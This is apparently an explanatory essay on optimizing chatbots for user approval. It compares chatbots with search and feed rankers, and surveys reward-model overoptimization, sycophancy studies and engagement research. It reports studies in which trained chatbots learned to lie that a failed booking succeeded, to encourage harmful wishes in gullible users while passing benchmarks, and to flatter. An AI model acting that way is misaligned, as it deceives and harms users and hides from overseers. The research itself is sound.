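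| | US order, September 2025 | EU decision, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User data | The data behind Glue and RankEmbed | Queries, results and their positions, clicks and other actions |
| How often | At least twice | Continuously, for up to five years per company, at least seven days after each search |
| What Google keeps | Models, ranking signals, raters' scores, data for training its Gemini chatbot models | Algorithms, account information, search histories, very long queries and queries with rare words |

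According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, each user in the shared data must be in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Companies that receive the data can't use it to train general-purpose AI models or to copy Google's results systematically, and independent auditors will check that they comply.

The EU decision also covers chatbots that search the web. Google argued that these chatbots are virtual assistants, not search engines, partly because they can't handle queries in which someone types a site's name to reach it. The Commission replied that they can. It added that a chatbot with web access has two parts, a language model that writes the answer and a search component that finds current information for it. The search component works the same way as an ordinary search engine. Google's Gemini app, for example,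 can base its answers on results from FastSearch, a search system that Google built mainly on RankEmbed, and so partly on clicks.

Mehta and the Commission disagreed about whether Google's search data gives its chatbot an advantage. Mehta refused to include the data used to train Gemini models, because there was little evidence that Google trained them on user data and the Gemini app had no distinct lead over other chatbots on factual accuracy and other benchmarks. The Commission found that Google's chatbots were better than rivals such as ChatGPT and Claude at searching for and retrieving web content, and attributed this to data from Google Search. Both findings can be true, because a chatbot can be better at finding pages without giving more accurate answers overall.

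Both orders are under appeal. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google asked the EU's General Court to overturn the Commission's decision, arguing that it would have to hand over private searches "without sufficient anonymization". Google had said in April that its security team needed less than two hours to link searches to named people under the Commission's proposed rules. That test is weak evidence against the final rules, because the Commission revised its measures in June and July. Under the decision, Google has until January 2027 to set its prices for the data.

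The US Justice Department and Google both appealed. They jointly asked the appeals court in Washington to give the case priority and hear arguments as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

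## Optimizing approval when the model writes the content instead of selecting it

Search engines and feeds are selection systems, while a chatbot is a generative system, which writes its answers even when it also selects web pages to draw on. Companies train both kinds of system partly on approval, meaning any sign that people like what they get, such as a click, a thumbs-up or a preference for one reply over another. The argument that approval is a more dangerous target for a chatbot than for a feed has four premises.

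A language model can write new content, whereas a recommender can only select from what people have already made. YouTube's click-driven system, for example, could promote a misleading thumbnail only after somebody had uploaded it. Much of the content that would win approval is never published, because it is illegal, embarrassing or of interest to only one person. A language model can write any of it, and will do so often if its training has made it likely.

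A model can also tailor what it writes to one user. Upworthy needed many readers for each story, so its editors looked for the headline that worked best on average. A chatbot's reply costs so little that it can be written for one person, and the user's messages often contain information that would help persuade them. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, an opinion article from June 2026, Brady and Finkel add that chatbots speak in the first person, adapt to people's reactions in real time and are trusted in a way that Facebook's feed never was.

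Other YouTube users could see the reply girls' videos and complain about them. Normally only one user sees a chatbot's reply, and that user may be the person it misled, although the developer can often read the logs. Personalized feeds are also partly private, since every video in a TikTok "rabbit hole" is public but only one user sees the sequence.

A ranker that learns that people click on outrage moves angry posts up the feed but doesn't change the posts themselves. A chatbot writes its own replies, so training it on approval changes what it writes, and what it learns in one kind of conversation can change how it replies in others.

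### A reply that comes up once in 10,000 times

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of a chatbot's possible replies to a message is harmful but wins very high approval, such as one assuring a user that she is right to stop taking her medication. A system that picks the most approved of 100 replies can show the harmful one only if it is among them. The probability of that is:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ = 1.0%

Training instead raises the average score of the model's replies, usually minus a penalty of λ times the new model's distance from the original. This distance is usually measured by the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier each reply has become, averaged over the new model's replies. If the original model gave a reply once in 10,000 times and the new model always gives it, the KL divergence is ln 10,000, or about 9.2.

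Let the harmful reply have an original probability of p₀ and a score Δ points above all the others, which score the same. The best trade-off between score and distance then gives it the probability:

p = p₀e^(Δ/λ) / (p₀e^(Δ/λ) + 1 − p₀)

Here are the results for a lead of two points:

| How the system produces the reply | Chance that the user gets the harmful one |
|---|---|
| One reply from the original model | 0.01% |
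| Best of 100 replies | 1% |
| Best of 10,000 replies | 63% |
| Trained model, λ = 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Trained model, λ = 0.25 | 23% |
| Trained model, λ = 0.1 | More than 99.9% |

Training the model with a heavy penalty is safer than picking from 100 replies. But if a developer cuts the penalty to a fifth of that level, the model writes the harmful reply on its first attempt almost every time.

The example overstates the risk of chatbots relative to platforms, because a platform has billions of posts to pick from, not 100. If 1 post in 10,000 is harmful and highly approved, a billion posts include 100,000 of them, and a good retrieval system will find them. The pool is small only for content that fits one person's situation. No platform has 10,000 posts about a particular woman's quarrel with her sister over their mother's house, but a chatbot can write any number of replies about it.

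The formula also assumes that the harmful reply comes up during training. In a million training samples, a reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 comes up about 100 times, so a much shorter run might miss it. But if mildly flattering replies score well, training makes them common, and more flattering replies that used to be rare then come up often enough to be rewarded too.

### Overoptimizing a reward model

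A reward model only estimates approval. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimized more and more strongly against such an estimate. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with those of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which they called the gold model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

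At first both scores rose. After a certain point the small model's score kept rising while the gold score fell, which the researchers call overoptimization. Two formulas fitted the gold score, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence:

picking the best of n replies: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast replies improve at first, and β how soon the reward model's errors catch up. Both depend on the method and on the reward model's size and data. For the best of n replies, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25:

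| Replies to pick from | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The researchers chose the first formula using at most 1,000 replies and then tested it on 60,000, so this was a real prediction.

Picking the best of n replies also overoptimizes. Gao and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning at equal reward-model scores and found similar results, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. In practice, reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model. Sampling ten times as many replies adds only about 2.3 to the KL divergence from that model. Reinforcement learning starts each step from where the last one ended, and without a penalty on KL divergence, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. It can therefore go past the peak to divergences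 that selection would need an impractical number of replies to reach.

Part of the explanation is luck. If a reward model's score is true quality plus random error, replies score highest partly because they are good and partly because their errors happen to raise the score. If the errors vary as much as quality does, only half of an apparent gain is real. But ordinary random errors would only slow the rise in the gold score. Since it fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors were of a different kind or that something else was also going wrong.

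Larger reward models and more data both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, a reward model did little better than guessing. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, but the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Some newer methods train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. It also found that weaker models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

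Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly like this:

√min(log M, K)

The reasoning is that training resembles using noisy comparisons to pick the largest of many random numbers, and the largest of M such numbers grows only with the square root of log M. A developer who allows a KL divergence far beyond log M is optimizing against the reward model's errors. The researchers tested the data part of the law with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and that part explained 97% to 99% of the variation. If it holds for larger datasets, increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million would raise the ceiling by only about 9%.

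All these experiments use the judge's verdict as the ground truth, so they can measure the gap between the reward model and approval, but not the gap between approval and what is good for the user. More data narrows the first gap, but if raters prefer flattery, a million more ratings will only make the reward model better at predicting that preference, just as more clicks don't remove position bias.

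### Training on users' thumbs-ups

Like clicks, thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from users cost a company nothing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, let it talk to the simulated users again, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving. They used 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

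| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Supporting a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it, since simulated users then had a good experience | To leave out the drawbacks |
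| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the model had almost never behaved this way before except in some conversations about trying something harmful. The behavior also carried over to situations outside those used in training, which supports the premise that the model changes. Larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

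In the personal-problem setting, the researchers then made only some of the users easy to exploit, giving them background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. With just 2% of such users, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Behavior this narrow is easy to miss. If the chatbot encourages harmful wishes in every conversation with those users and in no others, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no examples.

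The harmful behavior also did not show up on standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, where the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original. Adding safety training data, up to 75% of the total, improved some benchmark scores but left most of the harmful behavior in place. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to discourage the trip instead, which is harder to detect.

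A chatbot can target a user because the conversation contains clues about who will give the rating. It usually knows nothing about a paid rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Much of the argument about personal fit therefore applies more to training on users' own feedback than to the usual method of training on paid comparisons.

The experiment's main weakness is that it used only simulated users, whose responses the researchers chose. They concede that the third setting, where trying something harmful always went well, was unrealistic, but argue that the result requires only a small minority of real users to rate this way. When they tried to optimize over conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbot did not become noticeably more harmful. Current methods may therefore be too weak to produce the long-range planning behind Russell's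 worry about recommenders.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence from real users. It used thumbs ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to study conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. It compared the thumbs-up rate for conversations with a moderate or severe risk to the rate for all conversations, and concluded that users rate the risky ones favorably, at least in the short term. But the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

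### Advice that takes the user's side

Before studying real participants, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 widely used models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. Given 6,560 statements about harmful acts, including deception and forgery, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. These rates count only replies that took a clear side, so they overstate how often a user gets an outright endorsement. On general requests for advice, the typical model took a clear side on fewer than a third of the questions.

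In three experiments with 2,405 people, the researchers compared replies that endorsed the person's conduct with replies that disapproved of it. The most realistic had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Compared with people who got the disapproving chatbot, those who got the flattering one:

- felt more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale
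- were less willing to apologize or make amends, by 0.49 points
- rated the replies 9% higher in quality
- were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions

Approval and benefit moved in opposite directions, much as Twitter users' engagement and satisfaction did for political tweets. Telling people whether a human or an AI wrote the reply didn't change how much it influenced them.

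Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot. They also left out neutral replies, because people tended to read them as support. Part of the difference may therefore exist because the disapproving chatbot made people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group without a chatbot, and its results are more reassuring. Each of the 1,500 participants made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or whether to support a policy. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

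The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would drive them apart. The more sycophantic version, which was 59 points more likely to mention a supporting argument, lost most of this moderating effect but didn't push people further apart than deciding alone. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

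Participants in the two studies probably wanted different things. People discussing their own quarrel want to have been right, while people choosing an investment mostly want to choose well, and a biased adviser can still give them facts they lacked. The studies also compared different amounts of flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred endorsement to disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann's preferred ordinary flattery to heavy flattery. Both results would follow if approval rises with flattery up to a point and then falls. In that case, maximizing average approval would produce a moderately sycophantic chatbot, though one that adapts to each user could still flatter each person as much as that person likes.

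### Models that compete for an audience

Competition may push a developer to optimize for approval more than it would choose to. El and Zou (2025) studied this in *Moloch's Bargain* by having language models write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote competing versions, and another language model played 20 people who each said what they thought and picked a favorite. The researchers trained the writing model on the majority's choice. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each simulated person had thought.

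The trained models won more often. In the social media setting, a version of Qwen, a Chinese open model, beat its untrained self in about 57.5% of contests. In a test with real people, 520 of 925 choices went to sales pitches from a trained version of Meta's Llama over those from the original. To see what had changed, El and Zou had another language model check the messages for problems. This table shows the share of messages with each problem before training and after training with text feedback:

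| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist language in a campaign | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in a campaign | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media post encouraging harm | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in a social media post | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

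Nine of the ten rates rose, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's rate on the same task fell by almost 29%. Most of the other changes are small, and some may come from retraining itself, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training regardless of the new goal.

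The examples show why approval lets errors through. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. The simulated audience saw only the messages, so an invented detail could win votes without losing any, much as clickbait headlines win clicks.

### Publishers already write for the ranker

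One objection is that selection systems also produce new content, through the people who supply them. The reply girls and BuzzFeed both made content because a ranker rewarded it. Brady and Finkel describe the same process in ordinary users, who post more outrage after their earlier outrage has earned likes and shares. A platform and its producers together form a generator trained on approval, with no penalty for moving away from its original behavior.

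This objection is largely right, and it weakens the premise that selection systems can show only what already exists, because over a few years producers change what they make to suit the ranker. But this is much slower than optimizing a model that writes the content. Upworthy ran about 32,000 headline tests in more than two years, while Williams and colleagues prepared four times as many opening situations for one set of experiments. Producers also need an audience large enough to justify their work, so they can't easily write for one vulnerable person, and people can complain about what they publish. The objection therefore leaves the premises about personal fit and privacy mostly intact.

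### One model is easier to correct than a million publishers

A developer has far more control over its chatbot than Facebook had over its publishers. Facebook could demote clickbait but couldn't make publishers honest, whereas a developer can reward accuracy directly, penalize distance from the original model, stop training early or withdraw a bad version. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a correction that prevents a model from agreeing with users' stated views more than it did before training, while otherwise changing the result of ordinary training as little as possible. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend toward more sycophancy, which suggests that companies have not optimized for approval alone.

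The best-known failure was an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI completed on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their anger and impulsive plans, although the company's A/B tests had looked good. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had probably weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

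By comparison, Facebook took nearly three years to cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, and it couldn't undo the habits publishers had formed in the meantime. Central control over a chatbot also has a drawback, because a mistake in one model reaches all its users at once, while publishers make different mistakes.

Control helps only if the developer can see the problem and wants to fix it. Developers may not see it, since the most harmful models in experiments by Williams and colleagues passed the benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers also have little reason to reduce flattery that brings users back. Brady and Finkel point to advertising, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in early 2026. They report that within six weeks the ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $100 million. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and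 Finkel reply that the danger is a business that earns more the longer people stay, whether or not advertisers can alter the answers.

Their article also answers the claim that chatbots, unlike social media, move people toward expert opinion, arguing that the studies supporting it used chatbots designed to challenge users' views with evidence. This doesn't explain Conlon and Schwardmann's result, in which an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot made people's choices more moderate. But nobody had optimized that chatbot for time spent, so the experiment can't show what an advertising-funded one would become.

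### When a feed fills with generated posts

Selection and generation are also becoming harder to tell apart, because AI-made clips now fill part of the feeds. A producer can have a model generate 100 clips, post them all and let the ranker find the one that people watch most. This is like picking the best of 100 replies, with the feed in place of the reward model, and the result is limited to what 100 tries can produce. If the producer then retrains the model on the clips that did well, as El and Zou did in their social media setting, that limit no longer applies.

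The risk therefore depends less on whether a product looks like a feed or a chatbot than on whether people's reactions are used to train the model that writes the content. A chatbot that isn't trained on its users' ratings is safer in this respect than a feed whose suppliers retrain their generators on viewers' reactions every night. Most of the feed's posts are still visible to more than one person, which is a protection the chatbot lacks. If a platform generated each clip for a single viewer and trained the generator on that viewer's watch time, it would lose that protection, and all four premises would apply to it.

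## Which ranking lessons carry over to chatbots

Engineers have spent two decades finding remedies for the problems with signals like clicks and watch time. Remedies that depend only on how people judge things also work for chatbots. Others require the system to choose from a fixed set of items, so they fail when it writes its own text.

### Length and style bias

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) is a website where a user types a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a strength, β, for each model, using the same formula that reward models use. People tend to vote for long, heavily formatted replies, much as searchers click the top result. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, therefore added a term for length:

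P(A wins) = 1/(1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

They estimated γ, the effect of length, from the same votes as the strengths, and added similar terms for headers, bold text and lists. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and A's replies are 600 tokens long while B's are 200 (a token is a word or part of one). Then z is 0.5. If γ is also 0.5, length accounts for 0.25 of A's lead of 0.41, and A would win only 54% of votes if the replies were equally long.

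With these terms, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length mattered most. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version of the model, in which the coefficient was 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headers. That version also included emojis and tone. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

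Correcting for length is harder than correcting for position. A search engine can move a page from rank 5 to rank 1 without changing the page, but tripling the length of a reply changes its content. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer replies may also be better, for example when they explain each step of a solution, so correcting for length may remove credit for real quality. The effect of style on votes also varies with the task. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reported that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and Arena stopped correcting for style by default on its search leaderboard.

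Position bias in the original sense also occurs in chatbot comparisons. In 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats into comparisons between two models, and found that users favored the reply on the left. They also favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to correct for each bias. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for loading time.

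The lesson about presentation carries over to chatbots. Developers who train on votes without correcting for style will get longer and more cheerful replies. But the corrected scores are estimates that depend on which features of a reply count as style.

### Reweighting old logs

Inverse propensity weighting lets a search engine learn from clicks logged under an older ranker. A developer could try something similar with chatbot ratings by multiplying each logged rating by the new model's probability of writing that reply, divided by the old model's. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to write a reply, that reply's rating counts twice.

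But a model writes one token at a time, so the weight for a reply is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the new model is 1% more likely than the old one to choose each token of a 500-token reply, the weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. If it is 1% less likely, the weight is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. A rating of the first reply would count about 22,000 times as much as a rating of the second, although the two models are nearly identical.

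In practice, some ratios are above 1 and others below, and they partly cancel. Suppose they vary independently with a typical deviation of s. Then n logged ratings are worth roughly n × e^(−500s²) ordinary ones. For 100,000 ratings of 500-token replies, this gives:

| Typical difference per token | Equivalent number of ordinary ratings |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95,000 |
| 5% | 29,000 |
| 10% | 670 |
| 20% | Effectively none |

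Reweighting therefore works only for tiny changes to a chatbot's model. It can handle larger changes when a ranker moves one item, because the weight then involves a single ratio, such as 60% divided by 15%.

Offline evaluation of a chatbot can reweight a few of its choices instead of its text. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used this approach to compare rules for when a health-coaching chatbot should use its software tools. Always using them scored 0.30 on the combined measure (95% interval 0.00 to 0.52), while never using them scored 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.20). The intervals overlap because the pilot had only seven users. The average also didn't show a large drop in satisfaction among users with low health literacy and high confidence in managing their own health.

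Another part of the click-correction method transfers more easily. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train reward models on actions such as copying a reply. They split a copy into two factors, as the position-based model splits a click:

P(copy) = P(user likes the reply) × P(user would act on it)

People often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good conversational one. Suppose users like 60% of both kinds. If they copy 80% of the factual answers they like, and none they dislike, there is a 23% chance that they liked an uncopied factual answer. If they copy only 20% of the conversational replies they like, the chance for an uncopied reply is 55%. A reward model that treats every uncopied reply as a failure would learn to penalize conversational replies.

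The method has the same weakness as click models fitted to logs in which each result always appears at the same rank. If users copy 12% of a certain kind of reply, they may like 60% of those replies and copy a fifth of the ones they like, or like 20% and copy three-fifths. A search engine can separate a page's relevance from the effect of its position by showing the page at different ranks, but whether users like a chatbot's reply and how often they copy replies they like both depend on the same text. Wang and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased if the model has the right probabilities for the unseen factors, but those are hard to get right. They also simulated the copies from datasets that already had ratings, so we don't know how well the method works on real users' copying.

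### Long conversations

People may talk to a chatbot for an hour because they enjoy it or because it keeps getting the answer wrong, so conversation length alone doesn't show how well the chatbot is working. Bing had the same problem with queries per session, which can rise when search results get worse.

Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with fictional characters, has tested training for longer conversations. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues labeled chatbot replies by assuming that the last one or two before a user left were dull and all the earlier ones were engaging. They trained a reward model on these labels. A 6-billion-parameter chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. This made conversations up to 70% longer.

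They also trained a reward model to predict whether users would press the button that asks for a different reply, and a third to predict both events. In a 30-day test on new users, each of the three did better than a chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
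| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Avoiding bad replies barely lengthened conversations, but it brought back about twice as many extra users as aiming for longer conversations did. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the second and third rows may be due to chance. Even in an app made for entertainment, conversation length was a poor guide to whether people would return. Users in the test weren't asked whether the app was good for them.

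Data from Zo, a chatbot that Microsoft ran in the late 2010s, support the same conclusion. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that the users with the longest sessions came back less often. This is only a correlation, and people who chat at length may simply satisfy their urge to chat.

Researchers have since tried to use the time people spend on a single reply. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) used eye and mouse tracking to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. These signals mattered more to the prediction than reply length, usually the strongest feature in a standard reward model. *RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small recommender partly on time per response. But a program simulated both the users and the times, so the reported gains are weak evidence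 about real users.

A signal that predicts preferences well can still be a bad training target. For example, a chatbot trained to increase reading time can do so by writing more, or by writing less clearly.

Measures of agents, which are chatbots that carry out tasks in several steps, can go wrong in similar ways. In June 2026, Arena began ranking agents by what happens in users' sessions, including file downloads, retries and signs of disapproval. One score, called steerability, measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. Suppose one model makes 20 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 18, while another makes 2 and fixes 1. The first would score 90% and the second 50%, even though the second made far fewer mistakes and left fewer unfixed. In September, Arena changed the score to count every turn it can judge. Two weeks later it corrected a similar flaw in a score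 for recovering from failed commands.

Time spent should not be a target for a chatbot. The case against it is stronger than it was for YouTube, because a person may keep typing only to get a task finished, whereas viewers who keep watching usually want to see more.

### Delayed effects

In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al.), a four-week trial of how chatbot use affects well-being. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a conversation type (personal, impersonal or open-ended).

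People who used the chatbot more each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than those who used it less, after adjusting for their starting levels. However, the researchers assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so people who were already getting lonelier may have chosen to chat more. Participants became slightly less lonely on average over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so this could have been the effect of the season.

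The randomized part of the trial is more reassuring. People assigned the engaging voice used it for about six minutes a day, compared with just over four for text, and were less dependent and less lonely than text users for the same amount of use. Some of these advantages shrank with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. So the more engaging design was not clearly worse for people, at least at a few minutes a day.

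A smaller three-week trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did have a comparison group, which played word games instead. It found that the companion chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to what a developer would optimize. They adjusted the internal workings of a Llama model to strengthen or weaken its relationship-seeking behavior toward users. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of the model every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. A developer who ran only a one-day test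 would have overestimated the relationship-seeking versions' advantage at four weeks by a factor of almost three.

People's attachment grew while the appeal faded, which Kirk and colleagues describe as "wanting" separating from "liking". The warmer versions made people sadder when conversations ended, and the sadness rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Four weeks of use brought no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health. Moderately warm versions did best on both appeal and attachment, which fits the earlier suggestion that approval peaks at a moderate level of flattery.

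*Living with AI Companions* (2026) is the longest study but has the weakest design. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion app, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, which the researchers link to less contact with other people. They adjusted for dropout but couldn't rule out that unhappy people were more likely to keep using companions.

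*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) is the study most like a holdout. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. The block lasted 14 days in one group and one day in the other. The 14-day group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked the chatbot. Working time, mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

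Two weeks after access returned, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. But only 442 people answered that survey, and those who dropped out may have differed between the groups. Participants also knew they were giving up access, which can affect how people answer questions about their social lives. The effect was larger for people with older accounts, but not for those who used ChatGPT more each day, so the usual measure of heavy use would not have shown this difference.

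These studies support the lesson that short tests can mislead, and they are a reason to measure outcomes outside the product. A chatbot that replaces a question to a colleague may get a high rating even if the user loses something by not talking to the colleague. A developer could include such losses in a surrogate index only after following people long enough to learn which early signs predict loneliness. None of the studies compared a chatbot trained for engagement with the same chatbot trained for something else, so they can't show how much of the harm comes from the training target.

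### What companies say about engagement and advertising

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It said it also tracked whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. When it announced plans for advertising in January 2026, OpenAI said it did not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and would keep ads separate from answers.

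Return visits are a better target than time spent. Chai's results and Bing's experience both suggest that people return to products that work. But Kirk and colleagues found that people can want to come back to a chatbot they enjoy less and less, so return visits alone can't show that a chatbot is useful. There is also pressure to raise them. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had told staff that autumn to increase daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

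In February 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would stay free of ads. It argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to maximize how long people spend and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. Brady and Finkel made the same objection to OpenAI's ads. Anthropic sells subscriptions and business services, so the position also suits its commercial interests. Subscriptions create a weaker incentive to maximize use, because people cancel products they don't use.

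### Asking after the consequences are known

Platforms improved their rankings by asking people whether a post had been worth their time. Even that question can come too early when a chatbot has given advice, because the person doesn't yet know how the advice will turn out.

Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot whether a television has a certain feature, and the chatbot doesn't know. If it says yes, the pleased shopper gives it five stars. If it admits that it doesn't know, it gets three. Now suppose that only 30% of such televisions have the feature, and that shoppers rate the chatbot again after the television arrives, giving five stars if the answer was right and one if it was wrong. Saying yes now averages 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 stars, which is less than the three stars for the honest reply.

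*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for training chatbots on ratings given in hindsight. A language model simulates what would happen if the user followed the chatbot's advice, and the rater sees that outcome before judging the reply. In tests on shopping, choosing restaurants and choosing online courses, ordinary training raised users' immediate satisfaction but made their actual results worse. Training on hindsight ratings largely avoided this.

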